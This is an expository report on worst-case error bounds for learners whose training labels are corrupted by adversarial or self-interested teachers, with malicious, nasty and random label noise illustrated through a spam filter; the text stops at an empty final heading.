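# Learning from adversarial or self-interested teachers: worst-case bounds and trust in supplied labels

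## What a learner needs from a teacher, and what a teacher can corrupt

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule from examples that come with answers. The teacher is whoever or whatever supplies those answers, and often the inputs too. It may be a group of hired labellers, the users of a product, a company selling data, or another model. Classical theory assumes the teacher is honest. Research on adversarial and self-interested teachers drops that assumption and examines how good a rule the learner can still count on finding when the teacher wants it to fail or has interests of its own.

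Gmail's spam filter learns from its users, and some of these teachers are spammers. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, described user feedback as key to the filtering. The filters learn when someone marks a message as spam or signals that they want a sender's mail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that advanced spammer groups regularly flag masses of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter, with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Other people abuse feedback systems in the opposite way, by reporting a competitor's legitimate content as abusive.

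Getting fundraising emails into the inbox instead of the spam folder can be worth millions of dollars to political campaigns over time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). In August 2026 Google announced a programme that lets campaigns bypass the spam filter more easily, provided that users mark less than 0.3% of a campaign's mail as spam. On a mailing of 100,000 messages, 300 spam reports reach that limit.

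### Examples, rules and error

A message is an input, x. Its label, y, is 1 for spam and 0 for wanted mail. An input with its label is an example, and the m examples the learner receives make up the training set. The theory assumes a target, c, which is a true rule that assigns the correct label to every message. This is an idealisation for spam, since people disagree about which messages are junk. But learning requires some regularity in the labels. Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that if a fresh coin toss decided each label, nobody could learn to predict the next one.

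The learner also has to narrow its search, so it fixes in advance a hypothesis class H, a set of rules that it assumes includes the target. For simplicity, suppose the filter receives one number per message, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the wording resembles a sales pitch. H then consists of threshold rules, each of which classifies a message as spam if its score is at or above a cut-off t. The true cut-off is t*.

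Messages come at random from some source, which follows a probability distribution D unknown to the learner. The error of a rule h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh message from that source:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], where x comes from D.

The learner cannot observe this number. It can only count how often a rule disagrees with the training set.

### How much honest data is enough

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard guarantee in 1984, and it goes by the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner names two small numbers, an accuracy ε and a confidence parameter δ. A PAC learner then needs only some finite number of honest examples, m, which depends on ε and δ, to output a rule h that satisfies

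Pr[error(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for every target in the class and every distribution D. The probability is over the random draw of the training set. Servedio explains why both numbers have to be there. Ruling out every mistake could require seeing every possible message, including very rare ones, so the learner settles for an error of ε. And an unlucky learner may receive a wildly unrepresentative sample, so the guarantee allows for failure with probability δ.

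Suppose the threshold filter sets its cut-off at the lowest score that any user has reported as spam. If the reports are honest, this cut-off never falls below t*, and the filter's only mistakes are spam messages that score between t* and the cut-off. Consider the range of scores just above t* into which a new message falls with probability ε. (If spam makes up less than ε of all mail, the error is already below ε.) A single training message in that range brings the cut-off into it, which limits the error to at most ε. All m training messages miss the range with probability (1 − ε)^m, so m must be large enough to make this at most δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 90 messages suffice, because 0.95^90 is just under 0.01.

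On honest data, this procedure is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, calls ERM the first and natural approach that researchers tried. When the labels are correct and the target is in the class, at least one rule agrees with every training example, and ERM returns such a rule.

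For a class with finitely many rules, a short argument shows that this is good enough. Take any rule whose error exceeds ε. It agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule in the class survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules. Setting this equal to δ and solving gives the bound that Servedio states:

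m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose a richer filter checks twenty yes-or-no features of a message, and each rule requires every feature to be present, requires it to be absent or ignores it. That makes 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion. With the same ε and δ as before, 532 honest examples are enough. (Finding a rule that fits them all can still be a hard computation for some classes, which is a separate problem.)

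Counting the rules does not work for thresholds, because there are infinitely many possible cut-offs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, replaces the count. It is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can give a single message either label, depending on whether the cut-off is above or below the message's score. But no threshold can label the lower-scoring of two messages spam and the higher-scoring one wanted, so d = 1. If the filter instead blocks scores between two limits, a and b, it can label two messages in all four ways, because an interval can cover both scores, either one or neither. With three messages, an interval that covers the lowest and highest scores also covers the one in between, so d = 2.

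The amount of honest data that learning requires grows linearly with d. *Learnability of Competitive Threshold Models* (2022) restates the textbook result that, up to constant factors, every learner needs at least (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case, and ERM succeeds with (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Høgsgaard credits Hanneke and Larsen with learners that match the lower bound. Both methods run ERM as a subroutine.

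ERM works because a rule's training error, the share of mistakes it makes on the training set, approximates its true error, which the learner cannot see. For one fixed rule and 1,000 independent messages, the two are within five percentage points of each other with probability above 98%, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. When d is finite, a large enough sample gives the same kind of guarantee for every rule in the class at once. Suppose each rule's training error is within ε/2 of its true error. The rule that ERM picks has a training error no higher than that of the best rule in the class. Its true error can exceed its training error by at most ε/2, and the best rule's training error can exceed that rule's true error by at most another ε/2, so ERM's rule is at most ε worse than the best one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026)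 sets out the same two steps, from counts to probabilities and from the best count to a nearly best rule.

The argument relies on three assumptions about the data: the labels are correct, the messages are drawn independently at random, and they come from the same source as the mail the filter will later classify. A teacher can violate any of these assumptions.

### What a teacher can control, and what it wants

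The simplest thing a teacher can corrupt is the label. For example, a spammer can mark an obvious spam message as "not spam". A more powerful teacher can also change the input, so that the learner receives a message no honest sender wrote.

Who chooses which examples get altered matters a good deal, and Diochnos uses this to distinguish noise from poisoning. Under noise, chance determines which examples the adversary may alter, while in poisoning the adversary chooses them, up to a budget. Older literature does not always use the terms this way. In malicious noise, an adversary can replace a random fraction η of the examples (the corruption rate) at will. In nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole training set and then chooses which fraction η to replace.

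Teachers can also add examples, which a spammer can do just by sending mail. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends out "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart. If users leave the harmless version in their inboxes, the filter learns to let the pitch through, even though the label is correct. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes attacks in which the adversary has no control over the labels as "clean-label" poisoning. These include truthful insertion, the addition of correctly labelled examples chosen to mislead.

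A teacher can also do the opposite and withhold information. If a filter treats unreported mail as wanted, a user who never reports anything is still supplying labels. In other settings, the teacher holds all the data and the learner sees only what the teacher passes on. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) models a user who privately observes a dataset and sends a free, uncheckable report to the learner, who must guess the data from it. A subtler way to influence the learner is to control who judges what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who assigns people to items based on their past judgments, and shows that the assignment can steer what the model learns even though everyone answers truthfully.

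What a teacher does with these powers depends on what it is after. For the spam filter, aims and means combine roughly like this:

| Aim | False labels | Chosen or added messages | Withheld evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General failure | Report ordinary mail as spam in bulk | Send spam padded with everyday words, so that the filter starts to block ordinary mail | Leave whole kinds of spam unreported |
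| One wrong prediction | Mark lookalikes of one planned message "not spam" | Send harmless mail built from that message's words | Leave near-copies of it unreported |
| A model that favours the teacher | Report a rival's newsletter | Have sympathetic users judge one's own mail | Pass on only the flattering feedback |
| Pay for little work | Click the same button every time | (no motive) | Skip the difficult messages |

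Security researchers have mostly worked on the top half of this table. Barreno and colleagues sort attacks by whether they influence the training data, whether they let bad messages in or keep good ones out, and whether they target one message or many. In their work, the attacker generally gains what the defender loses.

Economists and some learning theorists start with teachers who do not want the learner to fail. In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) cite the fashion chain Zara, which predicted demand at each store partly from information that store managers sent in. Popular items were scarce, so managers had a reason to misstate the quantities they needed, and there is ample evidence that many did. Such a manager otherwise wants accurate forecasts. Changing what managers gain by exaggerating may therefore stop the false numbers, but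 the same approach would not stop a spammer, who gains from the filter's mistake itself.

### What a worst-case guarantee promises

A worst-case guarantee specifies what the teacher can do and holds whatever its motives are. The learner commits to a method, and the teacher, which may know that method, the target and all the data, then does as much damage as its powers allow. The guarantee is that error(h) ≤ ε still holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every target in the class, every distribution and every strategy open to the teacher. PAC learning already gives this kind of guarantee for any distribution D, and the worst-case version extends it to any strategy the teacher can use.

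A worst-case guarantee covers lazy, biased and confused teachers as well as malicious ones, provided they stay within the powers it assumes. This breadth makes it attractive for security work. Barreno and colleagues prefer to err on the side of overestimating the attacker, and NIST gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for studying attackers with full knowledge of a system. But the assumed powers need a limit. Barreno and colleagues remark that if the attacker has arbitrary control over all of the training data, it is difficult to see how the learner could learn anything useful.

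Guarding against false reports can require many more training messages, as the threshold filter shows. If the filter puts its cut-off at the lowest reported score, one false report against the blandest message in the training set moves the cut-off to the bottom of the scale, and the filter blocks nearly all mail. (ERM proper would withstand a single false report of this kind, but not a large enough number of them.) A careful learner could ignore the five lowest reports and put its cut-off at the sixth. If users file at most five false reports against wanted mail, at least one of the six lowest is genuine, so the cut-off cannot fall below t*. But if every user was honest, the learner has discarded its five most informative reports and needs six training messages in the stretch just above t* instead of one. For the same ε and δ, that takes 259 messages instead of 90.

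Worst-case analysis can require extra data or, more seriously, end in a proof that learning is impossible. Such a proof may depend on a teacher or a distribution that never occurs in practice. Diochnos concedes that artificial, "problematic" distributions have often been a weak spot of PAC theory. Chen and colleagues call the adversarial view of noise "often too pessimistic" and prefer to model what the suppliers of data want. Their approach lets a learner get more from a less hostile teacher, but it depends on modeling the teacher's motive correctly.

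A limit such as five false reports is also an assumption, and someone has to enforce it. Bursztein advises people who build filters to cap the number of examples each user can contribute, so that no small group supplies much of the training data. The protection this gives depends on how many accounts one spammer can open, and Bursztein describes an active black market in accounts.

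## The lowest error possible when a teacher corrupts a fraction of the examples

A threshold filter that faces at most five false reports can regain the guarantee it would have with honest reports by collecting more mail, but this doesn't work if the number of false reports grows in proportion to the mail. Theorists therefore usually limit the teacher to corrupting a fraction η of the training examples, called the corruption rate, and ask what error remains with unlimited data. For η = 10%, the lowest possible error is between 5.6% and 20%, depending on how the teacher is allowed to corrupt the examples and whether the learned rule may answer with a probability instead of a fixed label.

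### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, a year after the PAC model. The training examples arrive one at a time. Independently for each example, with probability 1 − η the learner receives an honest one, a message drawn from D with its true label. With probability η, the adversary supplies any message with any label. The learner is not told which examples are honest.

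In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li allow the adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the target, the distribution and the learner's internal state. The PAC model assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so they did not want to assume that the errors have a convenient form.

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) defines a model in which the adversary acts only after the source has honestly drawn all m examples. The adversary reads the whole set, then replaces the examples it chooses with anything it likes. The number it may replace is random, with an average of ηm, so both adversaries control the same amount of data on average.

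For a spam filter, malicious noise is like a spammer who writes and labels a tenth of the training mail but cannot touch anyone else's. Chance decides which honest examples are lost. Nasty noise is like a spammer who has broken into the database and can delete the honest examples that would have exposed the false ones. A weaker intruder could read the whole database and choose which examples to corrupt, but could change only their labels. Theorists call this nasty classification noise, and this report calls it label-only corruption.

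### Two targets that produce the same data

Kearns and Li proved a limit on malicious noise using what they call the method of induced distributions, in which the adversary makes two different targets produce identical training data. Diochnos restates the proof for a learner with a single source of examples, using only two messages.

Suppose honest mail consists of a common message u and a rarer message v, which arrives with probability ε. Two rules in the hypothesis class, c₁ and c₂, both label u as spam, but c₁ labels v as spam and c₂ labels it as wanted. One of them is the target. A rule that gets v wrong has an error of ε.

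Whenever its turn comes, the adversary supplies v with the false label. The learner then receives three kinds of examples:

| Example | Probability | Per 1,000 messages, if η = 10% and ε = 11.1% |
|---|---|---|
| u, labelled spam | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | 800 |
| v with its true label | (1 − η)ε | 100 |
| v with the false label | η | 100 |

The two labels for v are equally common when (1 − η)ε = η, which means that

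η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this rate the learner sees v labelled spam half the time and wanted half the time, whether the target is c₁ or c₂, so more messages would not help it tell the two targets apart. If a learner labels v correctly with probability 1 − δ when c₁ is the target, it labels v incorrectly with the same probability when c₂ is the target. An adversary that can corrupt a larger fraction of the examples can do the same damage by leaving the extra ones unchanged.

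Solving the equation for ε gives a minimum worst-case error of η/(1 − η) for a fixed-label rule. At a corruption rate of 10%, the worst-case error is at least 11.1%, and guaranteeing an error below 1% requires a corruption rate below 0.99%. Valiant had already suggested in 1985 that learning "is only feasible with very low error rates". The proof requires only that the hypothesis class contain two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another.

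### Why ERM reaches this floor

Given enough data, ERM's error exceeds this floor by at most a small margin. Take 1,000 messages again, 100 of them from the adversary. The true target disagrees with at most those 100. ERM picks a rule that disagrees with no more messages than the target does, so that rule also disagrees with at most 100. At worst, all 100 are honest messages, which gives an error rate of 100/900, or 11.1%, on the 900 honest messages. In general, the rate is at most ηm/((1 − η)m), or η/(1 − η).

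Coin tosses decided which examples were corrupted, so the 900 uncorrupted messages are still a random sample of uncorrupted mail. If the sample is large enough, the rule's error on these messages is close to its true error.

Getting very near the floor takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* (1996) shows that ERM needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples when Δ, the gap between ε/(1 + ε) and η, is small compared with ε. For η = 10%, where the floor is 11.1%, lowering the target error ε from 12% to 11.5% multiplies this lower bound by about five. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs fewer examples for the class of all subsets of d elements.

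Kearns and Li also proved that, for some classes, a learner can tolerate a higher rate of malicious noise if it uses both positive and negative examples. Several early algorithms learned from positive examples alone. The simple threshold filter, which a single false report can ruin, does too, since it uses only the spam reports.

### Answering with a probability

The two-message argument assumes that the filter always gives v the same label. If the filter instead labels each copy of v by a fair coin toss, it mislabels half of them whichever rule is the target, so its error is ε/2. At a corruption rate of 10%, this lowers the error from 11.1% to 5.6%.

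No other probability does better. A filter that calls v spam with probability p has an error of (1 − p)ε if v is spam and pε if v is wanted. The two add up to ε, so one of them is at least ε/2. For rules that may answer with a probability, the floor is therefore

η/(2(1 − η)).

The learner must toss the coin afresh for each prediction. If it tosses once, at the end of training, and keeps the result, its error is either zero or ε with equal probability. A PAC guarantee allows failure only with a small probability δ, so a one-half chance of the larger error does not meet it.

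Some surveys give the limit on malicious noise as ε/(1 + ε), which applies to fixed-label rules, while others give 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which applies to randomised rules. The larger limit comes from setting the lowest possible error of a randomised rule equal to the target error ε and solving for the corruption rate η. For a target error of 5%, fixed-label rules fail once the corruption rate reaches 4.8%, and randomised rules fail once it reaches 9.1%.

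A randomised prediction rule outputs a probability, which a spam filter can use without making a random choice. For example, it could show a doubtful message with a warning. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, compares this to weather forecasts, where a probability is more useful than a yes or no.

Showing that a learner can reach the lower floor took much longer than finding it. As Blanc recounts, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner can achieve an error below η/(2(1 − η)). They could get arbitrarily close to that error only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension d, they reached an error of 6/7 of the fixed-label floor, or 9.5% when the corruption rate is 10%. They asked whether a sample of reasonable size could be enough to get arbitrarily close to the lower floor, and said the question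 seemed hard.

Blanc answered this question in April 2026 with a learner that achieves an error of η/(2(1 − η)) + γ for any class with finite VC dimension d, where η is the fraction of examples the teacher corrupts and γ is any small margin. The learner needs on the order of d/γ² examples. The result also corrects Kearns and Li's remark that everything in their paper holds for randomized learning rules. Their threshold of ε/(1 + ε) does not hold for such rules, at least with a single source of examples.

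### How Blanc's learner works

The learner does not know which examples are honest. But it can reason about each candidate target in turn. If c is the target, every example that contradicts c must have come from the adversary. Blanc's learner looks for one randomised rule h that satisfies the following condition for every c in the class:

expected mistakes of h on the examples that agree with c ≤ ½ × the number of examples that contradict c.

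One of these candidates is the real target. At most about ηm examples contradict it, so h makes at most ηm/2 expected mistakes on the examples that agree with it. Those include all (1 − η)m honest examples, so dividing by (1 − η)m bounds h's expected error rate on the honest examples by η/(2(1 − η)). In the two-message case, 100 reports contradict c₁, and a coin toss on v is expected to make 50 mistakes among the 100 reports on v that agree with c₁. The condition therefore holds with equality for c₁, and by symmetry for c₂. The condition doesn't depend on η, so the learner need not know the corruption rate.

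To find such a rule, Blanc writes the condition as a loss function. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let h̄(x) be the average answer of h on x, a number between −1 and 1. The loss of h̄ against a candidate c is the average over the training set of

c(x)y(2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y.

An example that agrees with c contributes four times the probability that h gets it wrong, and one that contradicts c contributes −2. The condition above therefore means that the loss is at most zero. The loss is linear in h̄, so the loss of a mixture of two rules is the average of their losses, weighted by their proportions in the mixture.

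Blanc uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove that a single rule can meet the condition for every candidate at once. The proof considers a game in which the learner picks a rule, an opponent picks a candidate target, and both may randomise. By the theorem, it does not matter who commits first, so we can assume that the opponent starts by announcing how much weight it puts on each candidate. The learner then only needs a rule whose average loss under those weights is at most zero.

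That is a much easier problem, because the learner can solve it one message at a time. Let t be the weighted average of the candidates' labels for a message. If the learner's average answer is g, the average loss is 2t − g(1 + t) when the training label is +1, and −2t + g(1 − t) when it is −1. Both are at most zero as long as

2t/(1 + t) ≤ g ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

Suppose candidates with 60% of the weight call the message spam, so t = 0.2. Then g must lie between 0.33 and 0.5, which means the rule calls the message spam with a probability between 67% and 75%. That probability is higher than the majority's 60% share of the weight, but below 100%.

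A majority vote has this effect. If 60% of the weight is on spam, seven rules drawn at random will have a spam majority more than 60% of the time. Blanc's rule takes the majority vote of seven drawn rules with probability 16/19 and otherwise follows a single drawn rule, so in this example it calls the message spam 69% of the time. Seven is the smallest odd number of voters for which the majority vote favors the heavier side strongly enough when the candidates are almost evenly split. The class of seven-rule majority votes has a VC dimension at most a constant times d, which keeps the sample size proportional to d.

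The majority vote is necessary. Suppose the hypothesis class says that exactly one of ten senders is a spammer. None of the uncorrupted mail comes from the spammer, and the adversary uses its 10% to supply mail from that sender marked "wanted". The learner then sees equal amounts of mail from the ten senders, all marked "wanted". Every rule in the class flags one sender as the spammer, so if the learner picks among these rules at random, the probabilities of flagging each sender sum to one, and its error can reach 10%. A majority vote of rules that flag different senders flags nobody, which is correct on the uncorrupted mail.

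The learner builds up the weights in rounds. It starts with one candidate, forms the corresponding rule, and runs ERM on a reweighted copy of the training set to find the candidate with the largest loss. It then shifts some weight to that candidate and repeats. After O(1/γ) rounds, no candidate has a loss above γ. This procedure is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard algorithm in convex optimisation. Blanc credits ChatGPT-5 with suggesting the connection.

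### When the adversary picks its examples

One step of the argument for ERM fails under nasty noise. The rule that ERM picks still makes at most 100 mistakes on the 900 honest messages that remain. But the adversary chose which 100 to remove, and the rule may be wrong on all of them. It can therefore make as many as 200 mistakes on the original 1,000 honest messages, an error of 2η.

Bshouty and colleagues showed that no fixed-label rule can guarantee an error below 2η, where η is the corruption rate. Suppose one message makes up 20% of honest mail, and two candidate targets disagree about its label. The adversary flips the label on half the copies, which is a corruption rate of 10%. The message's labels are then evenly split under either target, and a filter that commits to the wrong one has an error of 20%. Because this adversary changes only labels, the lower bound of 2η also applies to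 label-only corruption.

Testing the filter on mail from the same source would not reveal the problem. Half of the test labels for this message would also be false, so the filter would appear to have an error of 10% whichever label it chose. Blanc notes that ERM is already optimal for learners that aim only to match the corrupted labels. The factor of two appears when error is measured against the true target.

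When the teacher can corrupt only the labels, randomised prediction again halves the lowest possible error, from 2η to η. Blanc's learner for this case looks for a rule that disagrees with each candidate at most γ more often than the training labels do. The labels disagree with the true target on a fraction η of the examples, so the rule's error is at most about η. Researchers in algorithmic fairness arrived at essentially the same condition, called multiaccuracy, as a way to keep a predictor's average error small on each of many groups of people.

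If the adversary can also replace messages, the algorithm for malicious noise still works, but its guarantee is weaker. It makes at most ηm/2 expected mistakes on the remaining honest examples and at most ηm on the removed ones, for a total error of at most 3η/2. The same bound follows from a conversion in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which turns a learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. The paper left open whether randomised rules could reduce this overhead, and Blanc's lower bound shows that they cannot.

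In a rough sketch of the lower bound, honest mail consists of message A (10%), message B (10%) and about a thousand other messages that share the remaining 80%. In a training set of 10,000, A and B appear about 1,000 times each and every other message about eight times. The adversary removes all but eight copies of B, puts the false label on those eight, and replaces the removed copies with falsely labelled copies of A.

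The learner now sees about 2,000 copies of A with evenly split labels. It also sees about a thousand messages with eight copies each, all consistently labelled, and any one of them could be B. Its best strategy is to guess at random on A, which adds 5% error, and trust the labels on everything else, which adds the full 10% for B. Doubting all the other labels to guard against B would add more error than it removes. The attack requires a rich class, because the target has to be able to label each message independently. The lower bound is 3η/2 minus a term of order 1/d, so it gives no useful bound for a threshold filter, where d = 1.

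A trustworthy sample of unlabelled mail would defeat this attack by showing that B makes up 10% of incoming mail, although B hardly appears in the training set. The learner could then toss a coin on B as well, and its error would fall to 5% + 5% = 10%.

Blanc proves that this works in general. For each candidate c, the learner estimates how much the adversary must have changed if c is the target. Labels that contradict c count as evidence of tampering, and so do messages that are more common in the training set than in honest mail. To combine the two, the learner takes a detector f, which flags some set of messages, and computes

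(share of training examples that contradict c or that f flags) − (share of honest mail that f flags).

Each candidate's estimate is the largest value over a suitable family of detectors. The true target's estimate cannot be much above η, since the adversary changed at most a fraction η of the examples. Blanc shows that there is a randomised rule whose error against every candidate is at most that candidate's estimate plus γ. Its error against the true target is therefore at most about η.

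This takes on the order of d/γ² labelled examples and, up to logarithmic factors, d/γ⁴ unlabelled ones. The unlabelled mail must be uncorrupted, but a mail provider can record what arrives on its servers without asking users to label it. Finding the rule efficiently is an open problem, even with ERM as a subroutine.

With a corruption rate of 10% and plenty of data, the lowest errors that a learner can guarantee are as follows:

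| What the adversary can do | Fixed-label rule | Randomised prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a random tenth of the examples (malicious) | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Choose a tenth and replace them (nasty) | 20% | 15% |
| The same, but the learner knows the input distribution | 20% | 10% |
| Choose a tenth and change only their labels | 20% | 10% |

Tossing a coin on every message gives an error of 50% without any data, so a guarantee of 50% error is no better than guessing. The guarantee for fixed-label rules rises to 50% at a corruption rate of 25% under nasty noise and 33% under malicious noise. For randomised rules under malicious noise, it reaches 50% only when the corruption rate is also 50%.

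ERM is optimal throughout the fixed-label column, but no single algorithm achieves every number in the other column. Suppose a message makes up 15% of the training set, and two thirds of its labels are "spam". Under malicious noise at a rate of 5%, the adversary may have supplied all the "wanted" labels, so the filter must answer "spam" at least 75% of the time to achieve the optimal guarantee. Under label-only corruption at a rate of 10%, the adversary may have flipped all the "spam" labels, so the filter must answer "spam" at most 67% of the time to achieve the optimal guarantee. If the type of corruption is unknown, the learner can use the algorithm for malicious noise, which keeps the error to about 3η/2 in all of these settings.

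### Does the floor depend on one frequent message?

The proofs for fixed-label rules rely on a single message that appears many times. In the first example, v accounts for 200 of the 1,000 training messages. Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a practical system could memorise the right label for such a frequent input. The training labels for v are evenly split, so they don't reveal which label is right, but an employee of the mail provider could open the message and decide within a minute whether it is spam.

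Splitting v into a thousand different messages, each with a thousandth of its share, gives a good objection to the fixed-label column of the table. The target labels each message independently, and the adversary sends contradictory labels for all of them. The learner can toss a coin once for each message and use the results as the labels in a fixed-label rule. This rule almost always mislabels close to half the messages, so its error is close to ε/2, whereas with a single message it was either zero or ε.

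Blanc proves more generally that if no message makes up more than a share p of honest mail, a learner can convert any randomised rule into a fixed-label rule, adding error on the order of √(p ln(1/δ)). For p = one in a million and δ = 0.01, this expression is about 0.2 percentage points. A provider that checks its most frequent messages by hand could therefore use a fixed-label filter and get close to the error rate of a randomised one.

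The lower bound on a randomised learner's error under malicious noise does not require any single message to be frequent. Suppose two candidate targets disagree on a share ε of honest mail. Any answer on one of those messages is wrong for one of the targets, so a rule's errors against the two targets add up to at least ε. At least one of these errors is therefore ε/2 or more, however many different messages make up the disputed share.

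Spreading the dispute over many messages does increase the number of labels that must be checked. One check was enough for v, but a thousand independently labelled messages need a thousand checks, and 500 checks leave half of the ambiguity. A more structured class needs fewer checks. Two threshold rules disagree on every score between their cut-offs, so one verified label from that range rules out one of them.

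For a corruption rate of 10% to cause the largest possible error under malicious noise, two rules in the class must also disagree on 11.1% of honest mail. If all the rules in the class agreed on 98% of honest mail, no adversary could push the error above 2%.

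## Why it matters which labels are wrong, and how hard they are to correct

A teacher who can choose which tenth of the labels to flip can force a fixed-label rule into an error of 20%, however much data the learner collects. If the tenth is chosen at random instead, ERM can bring the error as close to zero as the learner likes. The number of wrong labels is the same in both cases, but the error depends on whether they equal or outnumber the right ones in some part of the mail. Even when the data identify the target, finding it can take more computing time than is available.

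### Random flips

In 1988, Angluin and Laird introduced random classification noise, the mildest model of wrong labels. The messages are unaltered, but each label flips independently with the same probability η. If η is 0.1, for example, every user hits the wrong button one time in ten.

Take a rule with true error e. It disagrees with a training label in two cases: the label is right and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)e, or the label is wrong and the rule is right, which has probability η(1 − e). When both are wrong they agree, because there are only two labels. The sum is

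disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)e.

At a noise rate of η = 10%, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, a rule with 5% error disagrees with 14%, and a rule with 20% error disagrees with 26%. The noise narrows the gaps between the rules but keeps them in the same order. So for any η below 1/2, the rule with the fewest expected disagreements also has the lowest error. Diochnos points out that this is true even if the target lies outside the hypothesis class.

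The squeezing costs data. The gap between a perfect rule and one with error ε shrinks from ε to (1 − 2η)ε, and ERM is safe once it has measured every rule's disagreement to within half that gap. Measuring twice as finely takes four times as many examples, so the cost grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². For a class of |H| rules, this many examples are enough:

m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For the twenty-feature filter, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 as before, that is about 34,000 messages at η = 10% and 545,000 at η = 40%. Compared with η = 0 in the same formula, a flip rate of 40% multiplies the data by 25, and a rate of 49% multiplies it by 2,500. (The formula is loose at low noise. Laird later proved a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².)

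The learner doesn't have to know η in advance. If the target is in the class, the lowest disagreement rate of any rule in the class is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure guesses an upper limit on η of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, collecting more data each time, and stops when some rule's disagreement rate falls clearly below the guess.

### Flip rates that differ between messages

Users mislabel some kinds of mail more often than others. Many will report a newsletter they forgot signing up for, but few will mistake a message from their mother for spam. Massart noise allows for this by giving each input x its own flip rate η(x). An adversary may set all these rates, as long as none exceeds a cap below 1/2.

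The target still wins. On a message that rule h gets wrong, h disagrees with the label with probability 1 − η(x), while the target disagrees with probability η(x). The difference is 1 − 2η(x), which is smallest when the flip rate is at the cap. So

disagreement(h) − disagreement(target) ≥ (1 − 2 × cap) × error(h),

and the sample size above is still sufficient if the cap takes the place of η.

However, the order of the other rules can change. Suppose rule A is wrong on 5% of the mail, where the labels are always right, and rule B is wrong on 15% of the mail, where users flip 40% of the labels. Rule A's rate of disagreement with the labels is five percentage points higher than the target's, while rule B's is only three points higher. If the target were missing from the class, ERM would pick B, even though its error is three times that of A.

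Sloan studied malicious classification noise, in which an adversary gets a random fraction η of the labels and decides whether to flip each one. This adversary is no harder for ERM than random flips at rate η. Diochnos explains this by supposing that the adversary first flips every label it controls and then restores some of them. Each restoration removes one of the target's disagreements with the labels and at most one of any other rule's, so the target's lead over other rules never shrinks.

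### The same 10%, concentrated

Now suppose that all the false labels fall on one kind of mail, and that the hypothesis class contains classifiers that label this mail either way while labeling all other mail the same. In each row of the table, 10% of all labels are false.

| Share of mail affected | False labels within it | ERM's error with plenty of data |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | near 0 |
| 25% | 40% | near 0, at up to 25 times the data |
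| 20% | 50% | 0 or 20%, by luck |
| 19% | 53% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

The error jumps when false labels reach half of the labels on the targeted mail. It falls again if the flips are concentrated further, because the extra flips go to mail where false labels are already the majority. A teacher therefore does the most damage by giving false labels a bare majority over as much mail as possible. More data of the same kind only makes ERM more likely to learn the wrong answer, so the learner needs other information, such as who supplied each label.

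Diochnos gives an example that fits a filter that only counts how many of its twenty features a message has and stores one label for each count from 0 to 20. ERM for this filter is a majority vote among the messages with the same count. If each feature appears in half of all mail, independently of the others, messages with exactly ten features make up 17.6% of the mail. False labels on just over half of these, about 9% of the training set, reverse their vote and produce an error of 17.6%. If the same share of false labels had been spread randomly over all the mail, about 24,000 messages would have been enough for an error below 5%.

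A less flexible hypothesis class can be harder to mislead. Suppose 40% of mail is spam, and the teacher falsely labels the 19% of mail with the highest spam scores as legitimate. A threshold filter could fit these labels only by raising its cut-off above all the spam, which would contradict the correct labels on the remaining spam, 21% of mail. ERM therefore keeps the true cut-off, which contradicts only the 19% of labels that are false. To mislead ERM, the teacher would have to put the false labels just above the true cut-off, where the filter can fit them without contradicting any correct labels.

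Most of the labels on a class can be false without doing harm, if the learner knows how the errors are skewed. Suppose users report only 40% of each kind of spam and almost never report wanted mail. If unreported mail counts as wanted, 60% of the labels on spam are false, and a flexible filter that weighs all labels equally will let everything through. If the filter counts every report twice, the 40 reports per 100 spam messages count as 80 against 60 unreported messages, so it blocks spam. It still lets wanted mail through, because almost none of it is reported. In general, reweighting can work only if the two flip rates (the fractions of spam and of wanted mail that are mislabeled) add up to less than one. It does not help with a kind of spam that nobody reports.

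### When the best rule is too hard to find

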